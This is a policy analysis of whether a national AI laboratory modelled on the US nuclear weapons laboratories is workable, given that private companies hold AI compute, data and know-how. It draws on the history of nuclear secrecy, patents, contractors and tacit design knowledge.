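# Private ownership of AI expertise and the limits of the national laboratory analogy

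## What the national laboratory analogy assumes

A national laboratory is a research institution that the state owns or funds and gives a lasting public mission. The best-known examples grew out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed those bombs, and it and its sister laboratories have maintained the American nuclear arsenal ever since. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, officials and researchers have proposed a similar institution for it, a permanent public body of scientists that would give the state its own expertise in a dangerous and fast-moving technology.

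The nuclear laboratories worked under a government that controlled nearly everything in their field. In AI, the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, are private companies. They control the data and the compute (the processing capacity for training and running models), and they employ most of the people who know how to do the work.

The nuclear comparison nevertheless has official backing. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a congressional advisory body on China recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison offers little guidance on how to design a national laboratory, because the Manhattan Project was a crash programme with one product, while a laboratory has to remain useful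 for decades.

### Owners, operators and sponsors

Most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The state owns the site, the equipment and the results, and a company or university runs the work. The sponsoring agency sets the mission and the budget and chooses the contractor. The contractor hires the scientists as its own employees, outside the civil service, and the agency reimburses its costs and usually pays it a fee. When the contract ends, the agency can bring in another operator, which takes over the buildings, the files and most of the staff, so the state keeps the knowledge. This happened at Los Alamos in 2006, when a consortium succeeded the University of California, which had run the laboratory since 1943.

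A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a US research body outside the civil service that works for a sponsoring agency under long contracts and may not compete with industry. In return, the agency gives it closer access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor gets. An FFRDC is defined by its relationship with its sponsor, so it can also be government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO), a term that describes who owns the property. Los Alamos is both, while some other FFRDCs work from premises that their operators own.

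### Two proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* is a detailed plan for an AI laboratory of this kind. The Federation addresses it to the US Department of Commerce, which has a role in nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, Commerce would sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), and establish it within two years.

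NAIL would develop a science of measurement for AI, so that test results predict how a model performs on real tasks, and would turn its methods into standards that other countries might adopt. It would look for security problems in American and foreign models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and ways to get information about biological weapons. It would also tell the department which models or hardware might warrant export controls. It would do slow research into why models behave as they do and how to control them, as well as quick assessments when something new appears.

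The Federation considers both a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the National Cybersecurity FFRDC that Commerce already sponsors. TACK could not cover the full range of tasks, but it could start sooner and test whether the idea works. The Federation's benchmark for the full laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-oriented FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

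Neither budget would cover building frontier models. The Federation itself estimates that building one industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so NAIL would experiment mainly on models that others had already trained, and perhaps on small ones of its own. Even that would cost millions of dollars a year in compute.

Pay is a large part of the argument for an FFRDC over a bigger government office. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government employees, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Federal hiring is also slow, and owning shares in a private company complicates a move into government. An FFRDC is not bound by the federal pay scale or hiring rules. It could also offer researchers freedom to publish and work on problems that companies neglect. The Federation of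 American Scientists points out that many top industry researchers already look for university posts at much lower salaries.

The form has drawbacks. Commerce would have to show that no existing source meets the need, that the government has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and that funding will be reasonably steady. The operator must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC took about seventeen months from first public notice to signed contract, which is a long time in AI. The Federation also reports complaints about existing centres, namely micromanagement by the Energy Department, missions that gradually expand, and agencies that renew contracts without properly considering alternatives.

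NAIL resembles the nuclear laboratories more in its legal form than in its work. The Federation's chief example of success is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for the space agency NASA. The Federation mentions Los Alamos only as a centre that uses AI for scientific discovery. Both laboratories, however, develop their own technology. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the Mars rover Perseverance, so NASA needed nobody's permission to inspect it. NAIL would study other people's products, and the Federation proposes no power to demand them.

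Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, go further towards public ownership. They want publicly owned data centres, datasets and models, run by public employees, alongside the private ones. They would also regulate the private industry like a utility, for instance by separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers and requiring each to serve all customers on equal terms. They do not propose a national laboratory, but they cite the Manhattan Project as proof that the American government can innovate when it has to. They also cite the government's record of guarding nuclear weapons and state secrets as a reason for public servants to be the first to handle the most dangerous models.

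They worry that a government that depends on a single supplier must pay what the supplier asks, and that the supplier can withhold the service if it dislikes a policy. Sitaraman and Pascal find the same weakness in existing public schemes. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing time, relies on the dominant AI firms to contribute that time.

### Building, advising and checking

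A laboratory can build a technology for the state, advise officials about it, or check what others have built. Los Alamos has done all three for nuclear weapons, which makes it easy to overlook how much the requirements of these jobs differ.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* makes the plainest case for building. It argues that the government should train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including models that might be dangerous, because officials have no other way to learn of new capabilities years before the market reaches them. To do this, the government would need enormous amounts of compute and people who have trained large models before.

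A less expensive option is to use the national laboratories as advisers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Energy Department's laboratories help set hazard levels for AI models, with matching safeguards, much as the department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues for a dedicated AI organisation inside the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose expertise would also support national security evaluations. Such advisers are useful as long as they know roughly what the companies know.

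*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes closest to a worked-out budget for checking AI models. It proposes an enlarged version of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), that would cost $67–155 million a year after a set-up cost of $155–275 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column of September 2026, puts the present American testing agency's budget at $10 million a year. The proposed funding would pay for secure computers and specialists, but it would not by itself secure access to an unreleased model, which belongs to the company that trained it.

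### What it is worth to know more

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party knows something that matters to the other and that the other cannot easily check. In cases of hidden information, one side knows facts that already exist. The seller of a used car knows that the gearbox slips, and the buyer does not. In cases of hidden action, one side cannot observe what the other does after the deal. A homeowner who pays for a new roof cannot see whether the roofer laid the waterproof layer under the tiles, and may find out only when it leaks. A government that deals with a frontier developer faces both problems. It may not know what a finished model can do, or whether the company is keeping to the precautions it promised.

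The better-informed party can also bargain for more. Suppose a ministry wants a company to run a safety test that costs the company either $1 million or $3 million. The company knows which, but the ministry knows only that the two are equally likely. The ministry can make only one offer. If it must have the test, it has to offer $3 million, because a company with the higher cost would refuse anything less. A company with the lower cost then gains $2 million because the ministry did not know its cost. Economists call this gain an information rent.

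If the ministry has staff who could run the test themselves for $2 million, it can offer the company $1 million. A low-cost company does no worse by accepting, and if a high-cost company refuses, the staff do the work. The expected bill falls from $3 million to $1.5 million, even though the staff run the test only half the time. Sitaraman and Pascal similarly argue that the existence of a public option would discipline private suppliers, and that in-house experts would judge contractors' offers better. The reasoning holds only if the public staff can do the job, but it also applies to terms other than price, such as how long outside testers get with a model and what they may publish.

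That depends on know-how, or tacit knowledge, which is hard to transfer. It is practical skill in making a technology work, much of it learned by doing and never written down. A beginner can read the oven temperature in a recipe, but an experienced baker can feel that the dough needs another ten minutes. Written knowledge is available to anyone who has the papers, blueprints or computer code that contain it, and a court can order a company to hand those over. But a government that wants the judgement of the company's engineers has to hire them or work beside them for a long time.

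The distinction qualifies a common objection to the nuclear comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that technical knowledge can be copied without limit, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce plutonium and enriched uranium. This is true of published methods and of trained models, which are software, but much less true of know-how, which moves mostly when people change employers. AI could therefore be both hard to contain and hard for a government to master.

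### What a faulty analogy can teach

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The literature covers treaties, deterrence and inspectors well, but national laboratories are not a separate category.

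Hatz collects substantial objections from critics. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is intangible and hard to detect or verify. Non-state actors play a large part in AI research and development, and Hatz contrasts private industry's dominant role in AI with early state control of nuclear technology. Experts disagree about the risks of AI, and there is no shared alarm like that which followed Hiroshima. AI also develops quickly and unpredictably.

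Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not need the two fields to be alike. Nuclear strategy provides terms for describing rivalry between powers, including how rivalry over AI differs. Nuclear history provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It also makes bold proposals respectable, since serious people once made them. Discovering that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI also counts as a lesson, in her view.

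This is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker one of copying a nuclear institution. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity than the other uses do. A plan for an AI Los Alamos is a direct transfer, so the differences have to be examined one at a time, starting with ownership in the case of a laboratory.

### The claim and the questions

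This section tests the claim that a laboratory modelled on the nuclear ones presupposes that the state already owns the knowledge. The rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) illustrate this by requiring the operator to disclose its affairs to its sponsor. This addresses the information asymmetry between an agency and its own laboratory, but not the one between the agency and a frontier developer, which has signed no such agreement. Disclosure by the operator was nearly enough at Los Alamos because the secrets were inside the laboratory. Today even Los Alamos National Laboratory expects that dealing with frontier AI "will depend on close partnerships with the private sector".

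The claim that private ownership of AI expertise limits the national laboratory analogy may be too strong. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) grants that nuclear technology was under direct government control from its inception, but argues that origins do not matter in the end because states bring every technology that alters the balance of power under their authority for national security purposes. Private firms built the telephone networks, and governments later regulated them and required access. If AI follows the same course, private ownership will be temporary. But authority over a technology does not by itself provide the knowledge to build it. A law that gives the police access to a telephone line does not teach them to build an exchange, and a government that nationalised an AI company would get the machines sooner than the know-how. Private ownership is also likely to limit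 the analogy more for building AI than for checking it, since inspectors can often detect faults in machines they could not have designed.

Governments have needed expertise they did not own before, in wartime rubber and penicillin production, in aircraft design, in banking and in the testing of cars. Five questions make those arrangements comparable with the nuclear laboratories and with AI today:

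1. Who held the knowledge? The documents and the know-how may have been in different hands.
2. How did the state get at it: by owning it, buying it, ordering its disclosure, or asking?
3. What could the state find out by its own means, without taking the holder's word?
4. What could it do with the finding? An official who can stop a sale has a stronger hand than one who can only write a report.
5. Where did the arrangement fail, and was the cause something the state did not know or something it knew and could not act on?

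## How the American state came to own nuclear weapons knowledge

At the start of 1939, the American state owned almost nothing in nuclear physics. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom a few weeks earlier, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result. Most of the Americans who understood its military importance worked at universities. By the end of 1946, the government owned the materials, the plants and most of the inventions, and it decided who could talk about them.

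The first restrictions on nuclear knowledge came from scientists. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy, begins with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, who in February 1939 started asking colleagues not to publish fission results so that Germany could not use them. He failed that year, partly because the leading French group did not go along. In April 1940 a navy admiral told the scientists that the government would do nothing and that they should censor themselves. They did, with some effect. One paper they withheld included a measurement showing that graphite was an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a reactor's chain reaction. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water instead, which they could not get enough of during the war.

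Government bodies then adopted the practice. The civilian committee that ran early weapons research under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, made its chief investigators sign secrecy pledges and gave each person only the secret information that his task required. The army inherited these rules when it took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and applied them to many employees of companies and universities. No American government had done this before, and it meant that the state had begun to control knowledge held by people it did not employ.

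### Contracts and secret patents

Keeping an invention secret did not determine who owned it. French physicists had already applied for an American patent on a nuclear reactor. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, that application prompted Bush to set up a system of patent censorship. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development normally let contractors keep their patents and took a free licence for the government. For atomic work, it used a stricter clause that let the government decide who would own a contractor's inventions, and the government generally took ownership itself.

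A patent office inside the Manhattan Project, under Navy Captain Robert Lavender, collected the results. Between 1942 and January 1947 it recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed about 2,100 patent applications, covering everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". It filed them in secret under a First World War statute that allowed the Commissioner of Patents to keep applications secret, and examiners did not review them until their contents were declassified. One application from September 1945, on how a gas used in uranium enrichment corrodes nickel, became a patent in July 2004.

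In an interview carried by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008), Wellerstein described the aim as "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". Officials worried that an outsider might patent something first, and that the project's own scientists might use their patents to influence how the government used their work. Szilard wanted payment for a chain-reaction patent he had filed before the American project existed, and he tried to use his rights in the first reactors to gain a say in how the army ran the project. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, told him to sign the rights over or leave, and Szilard signed.

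Acquiring patents through contracts left a gap, because a contract covers only the work done under it. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had a federal contract. The inventors and the University of California's governing board both wanted the patents, though only a couple of board members knew what they covered, and Bush wanted them for the government. The dispute lasted a decade and ended with each inventor receiving $100,000. It did not delay plutonium production, which suggests that a patent gives its holder little power over a government that controls the factory.

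Wellerstein similarly concluded in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that patents now look inadequate, and perhaps unnecessary, for controlling nuclear weapons. They made more sense in 1942, when no law dealt with the bomb and patent law already offered a form of monopoly.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, the U.S. Congress replaced this patchwork with outright state ownership through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body, and required the President to transfer to it the Manhattan Project's plants, weapons, contracts, patents and technical information, including drawings.

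The commission's control started with materials. Congress defined fissionable material as "plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235" and anything else that the commission found could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The commission became the owner of all such material in the country, with compensation for the previous owners. Researchers and doctors could borrow some, but never enough for a bomb. Congress treated raw uranium more leniently. A mining company could own it but needed a licence to transfer it after it was mined, and the commission could requisition it.

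The commission also became "the exclusive owner of all facilities for the production of fissionable material". The only exception was research equipment too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, but had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspection by commission employees and get permission before subcontracting. Nobody could make or own an atomic weapon without the commission's authority.

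Congress went further than Bush had on inventions. It abolished patents on anything "useful solely" for producing fissionable material or for nuclear weapons, and revoked existing ones, again with compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose, even one with other uses, had to send the commission a complete description within sixty days, unless he had already described it in a patent application. This requirement meant that the commission did not have to discover private work for itself.

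Government lawyers got around the bar on nuclear weapons patents by describing bomb components as if they had ordinary uses. Wellerstein found the pressure switch from the first atomic bombs in a patent for bombs of any kind, with a drawing that plainly shows the cable harness of the Nagasaki weapon.

The most unusual part of the act concerned information. It defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. The commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish. Unlike ordinary government secrets, Restricted Data was secret without an official having to classify it, and the definition did not require that the data come from the government. On a literal reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design privately at home would have produced a state secret.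 Lawyers came to call this doctrine "born secret".

Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death if a jury recommended it. Every contractor had to promise in writing to withhold this data from employees until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them and the commission had approved them.

### The opening for civilian power

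This regime left almost no room for a private nuclear industry. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which begins by describing atomic energy as "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The act allowed companies to own and run reactors with a licence, although the government still owned the fuel for another decade. Firms could also apply for permits to see the Restricted Data they needed for civilian work.

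Congress also narrowed the patent bar. In the current wording, which OpenJurist reproduces, it covers only inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon, so a company can again patent a way of enriching uranium. Declassification followed, and the Patent Office issued a flurry of long-delayed patents on the calutron, the wartime machine that separated uranium with magnets. The rules for weapons did not change, but companies could now develop nuclear skills for their own businesses, and some of those skills were closely related to weapons work.

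### What the contractors knew

The government had a monopoly on owning nuclear weapons knowledge, but private companies always knew a great deal, because they had built and run the plants. Four of these companies show how the arrangement worked.

| Company | What it ran for the government | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, until 1946 | General Electric |
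| Tennessee Eastman | Magnetic uranium separation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until 1947 | Union Carbide |
| Union Carbide | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge, until 1984 | Martin Marietta |
| AT&T, through its manufacturing arm Western Electric | Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, 1949 to 1993 | Martin Marietta |

DuPont contributed industrial experience as well as labour at Hanford. Physicists in Chicago had designed the reactor with about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin in chemical plants, insisted on room for some 500 more. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it soon lost power because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. The operators got it running by loading the spare tubes.

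Knowledge inside the companies was uneven. Tennessee Eastman trained thousands of operators, many of them young women just out of school, to keep the calutrons' dials within limits without telling them they were separating uranium. Its managers and engineers knew much more. Union Carbide learned to run thousands of pumps and porous barriers as a single process. AT&T knew how to turn a laboratory design into equipment that a factory could produce reliably and that would still work years later, which is why President Truman asked it to take on Sandia.

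None of these companies could use its knowledge to control the programme, because the government was the only buyer, owned the sites and could bring in a successor. A firm that left could not sell enriched uranium or bomb components to anyone else. It also could not build a rival plant, because the law reserved such plants to the commission, or sell its knowledge, which was Restricted Data. Three of the four companies left without a break in production or research. The fourth, Tennessee Eastman, handed over a plant whose method the government was already abandoning for gaseous diffusion.

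The state's bargaining position was still weak in one respect, because the best companies did not need the work. DuPont took the Hanford job for a fee of one dollar, partly to avoid being accused of war profiteering, and wanted to leave as soon as the fighting ended. To persuade General Electric to replace it, the government agreed to build a nuclear research laboratory near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York. When the government needed new reactors for the hydrogen bomb programme a few years later, it went back to DuPont, which built and ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. AT&T ran Sandia without profit, but its president pointed out in 1949 that the Justice Department was suing to separate the company from Western Electric. The suit ended in 1956 with AT&T still owning Western Electric. It is hard to establish how much AT&T's defence work contributed to this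 outcome, but the Defense Department spoke up for the company.

The government could replace its contractors but could not easily force them to take on the work. It obtained their skill through favours and appeals to patriotism more than through money, and it never needed their permission to see what they were doing.

### Private research, a magazine and spies

The limits of the system appear in cases where someone outside it produced or obtained the knowledge. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium needed for bombs and reactors from the heavier kind. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than the diffusion plants at Oak Ridge did and is easier to hide. In the 1960s several American firms, among them Electro-Nucleonics, developed centrifuges with their own money. Their results were still Restricted Data because they concerned the production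 of bomb material. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission ended the privately funded work because it worried that the technique would spread to other countries. The firms had broken no rule, but they had no right to continue without the commission's consent.

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, got better terms. It planned to squeeze small pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers until the atoms fused, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who did classified work for the Atomic Energy Commission, also advised KMS's parent company. In an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics, he recalls going to the commission's Director of Classification once the company's founder, Keeve Siegel, realised what the research might be worth. KMS sought patents and got permission to continue at its own expense, under the commission's secrecy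 rules. In 1974 it reported the first neutrons from a laser-driven fusion pellet. Siegel died the next year, and the company came to depend on federal contracts.

The commission could deal with KMS on equal terms because its own scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, were also working on laser fusion and could judge the company's claims. Officials now treat such companies as partners. In August 2026 the NNSA, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, signed a memorandum with Pacific Fusion, a private company that was starting to build a fusion research campus in Albuquerque (NNSA, 2026). The memorandum includes support for research on the nuclear stockpile.

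The government could easily restrain KMS and the centrifuge firms because they wanted something from it. The radical magazine *The Progressive* wanted nothing from the government when it planned, in 1979, to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance. The Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons programme, went to court under the injunction clause of the 1954 act, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts how the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report on hydrogen bomb design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government dropped the case in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed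 similar material. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret doctrine can bind a citizen who has worked something out for himself.

Spies ignored the law. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a Soviet physicist's recollection of joining the secret police's atomic department after the war and finding about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki.

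Even with that delivery, the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the American original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave them whatever they needed. Much of the time went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that the rest went into developing skills that Fuchs could not pass on in writing.

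### Know-how in the weapons laboratories

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if a generation of designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A later generation could build them again, but it would have to repeat much of the original discovery instead of copying from the files.

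Their evidence includes the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a friend not to bother joining, because the task would be easy once the plutonium arrived. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

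Practical problems accounted for much of the growth. The simplest design fires one piece of bomb material into another, and the physicists had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military, but no existing gun was both fast enough and light enough for an aircraft. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun to work, so they had to crush a ball of it with explosives from every side at once. That required blocks of explosive without cracks or bubbles, detonators that fired almost simultaneously, and ways of shaping a metal that nobody had handled in quantity. Mathematics alone was not enough either, and much of their physical understanding of the problem came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids.

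The two sociologists studied the present-day laboratories by interviewing nearly fifty current and retired staff, including weapons designers and computer specialists, about unclassified matters only. MacKenzie's book reprints the study with the interview material. By the late 1980s designers worked with computer programs of up to a million lines, yet one said that the programs explained at best 95 per cent of what happens in an explosion and sometimes only 50. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured energy counted as pretty good. Designers filled the gap with experience, and a new one took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

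Producing the weapons took similar skill. Technicians at the plants judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough for bonding, because no instrument did it as well. Designers at Livermore decided which scratched parts still met the standard and handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the witnesses had an interest in giving this testimony. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a designer who says that only experienced designers can keep the weapons reliable is also defending his job. The interviews also concern unusually refined weapons. American designers had spent decades making bombs smaller and lighter, until some were close to the point where a slight error would spoil them, while larger and cruder bombs tolerate larger errors.

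Livermore opened in 1952, and its staff could read the Los Alamos files, but its first two bombs failed badly. One did not knock down the tower that held it. Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried fuel, uranium hydride, so the failures may reflect ambition more than lack of skill. Foreign programmes suggest that lack of skill was less of an obstacle, because their first tests all appear to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the British, several of whom had worked at Los Alamos, took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

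Livermore later ran its own experiment on the question. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from open literature. They produced a credible design, but they never had to build it, and when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, experienced staff told them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides physicists, from enriched uranium or plutonium to an organisation that can manage a huge construction project.

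The argument is therefore convincing for the American laboratories' work but doubtful for a first, crude bomb. Maintaining thousands of compact weapons requires people who have spent years on them, but a government or group that wants one large device may need such people much less. This is why state ownership of the material mattered so much.

### What kept the state informed

The government could not acquire this kind of skill by owning documents. The designers were employees of the University of California, which ran both Los Alamos and Livermore. Any of them could resign, but they could not practise the same trade elsewhere, because no private company could lawfully design a nuclear weapon on its own account and the penalties for taking the knowledge abroad were severe. Many physicists left for universities or electronics firms, but no competitor could hire away a design team and continue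 its work. Because the only buyer of weapons design was also the only employer, designers had long careers and newcomers trained slowly beside them.

The laboratories also learned by building and testing. Congress had listed federally conducted research among the main purposes of the 1946 act, to "assure the Government of adequate scientific and technical accomplishment". When a contractor reported a defect or a company such as KMS claimed a discovery, the government had people who had tried similar things themselves. Secrecy and the patent rules contributed much less to this expertise, though they kept others out and made contractors easier to manage.

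State ownership moved the information asymmetry inside the government, where officials in Washington still depended on laboratory scientists who knew far more than they did. Livermore was founded partly in response to this problem. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein recalls in Inference that Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's main advocate, had come to feel that Los Alamos was not working hard enough and wanted a rival laboratory. From then on, scientists at each laboratory were able and eager to find fault with the other's designs.

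Competition between the two laboratories gave the government little help where they shared an interest, as they did in continued testing. When the Clinton administration considered a complete test ban in 1995, it also had advice from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, which concluded that the country could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear explosions. The United States has not tested since 1992. Even so, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports senior managers at both laboratories as saying that confidence in the arsenal ultimately rests on their scientists' judgement. Although the government owns every weapon and every test record, it still has to trust its experts on whether the weapons would work.

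## Who holds frontier AI know-how, compute and data in 2026

The American government could replace the companies that ran its nuclear plants because it owned the plants, but it owns very little of what goes into a frontier AI model. A developer needs compute, a large body of data, a training method and people who have done the work before. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. The developer also collects records of how customers use the model. Private companies hold most of these resources, though not always the same companies, and outsiders can observe some of them much better than others.

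The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a rough measure of industry's share. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies produced 87 (91.6 per cent) on their own, universities produced one on their own, and companies and universities produced five together. The models come from a database whose editors select for record results, historical importance or many citations, so the list is not a census. It also cannot include models that a company uses internally and never announces.

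### Compute

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems from company announcements, rankings and web searches, and estimated missing figures from the number and type of chips. Between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading government and university machines. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

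The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one more large system could noticeably change the totals. But the shift in ownership is too large for one system to reverse. Governments are also more open about their machines than companies are, so the missing systems are probably mostly private.

In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22 per cent of the performance of the largest known private one, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, cost about $600 million. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion.

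The gap has since grown much wider. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, forecast that the company's next machine, Colossus 2, would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI compute. El Capitan has the capacity of about 44,000 H100s, or 3 per cent of that forecast. Colossus 2 may still be somewhat smaller than planned. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 946 megawatts in November 2026, enough for roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents with recent Nvidia chips. El Capitan would then have 4 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

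The government is also building AI supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as the largest planned for the department's laboratories. Each chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so Solstice would have a little under a fifth of the capacity forecast for Colossus 2. That would nearly restore the March 2025 ratio if the companies stopped building, but according to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

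The state is unlikely to catch up, given companies' spending plans. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI portion serves customers instead of training new models. But the largest annual budget that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed for an enlarged CAISI was $155 million, about two hours of that spending.

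The companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

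| Developer | Compute in use, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Outsiders can make such estimates because data centres cover large sites, draw as much electricity as cities and appear in satellite images. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates the computing power that developers themselves use. OpenAI disclosed that its computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's researchers converted that into chips using Nvidia's sales in each year, and got 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services,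 gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

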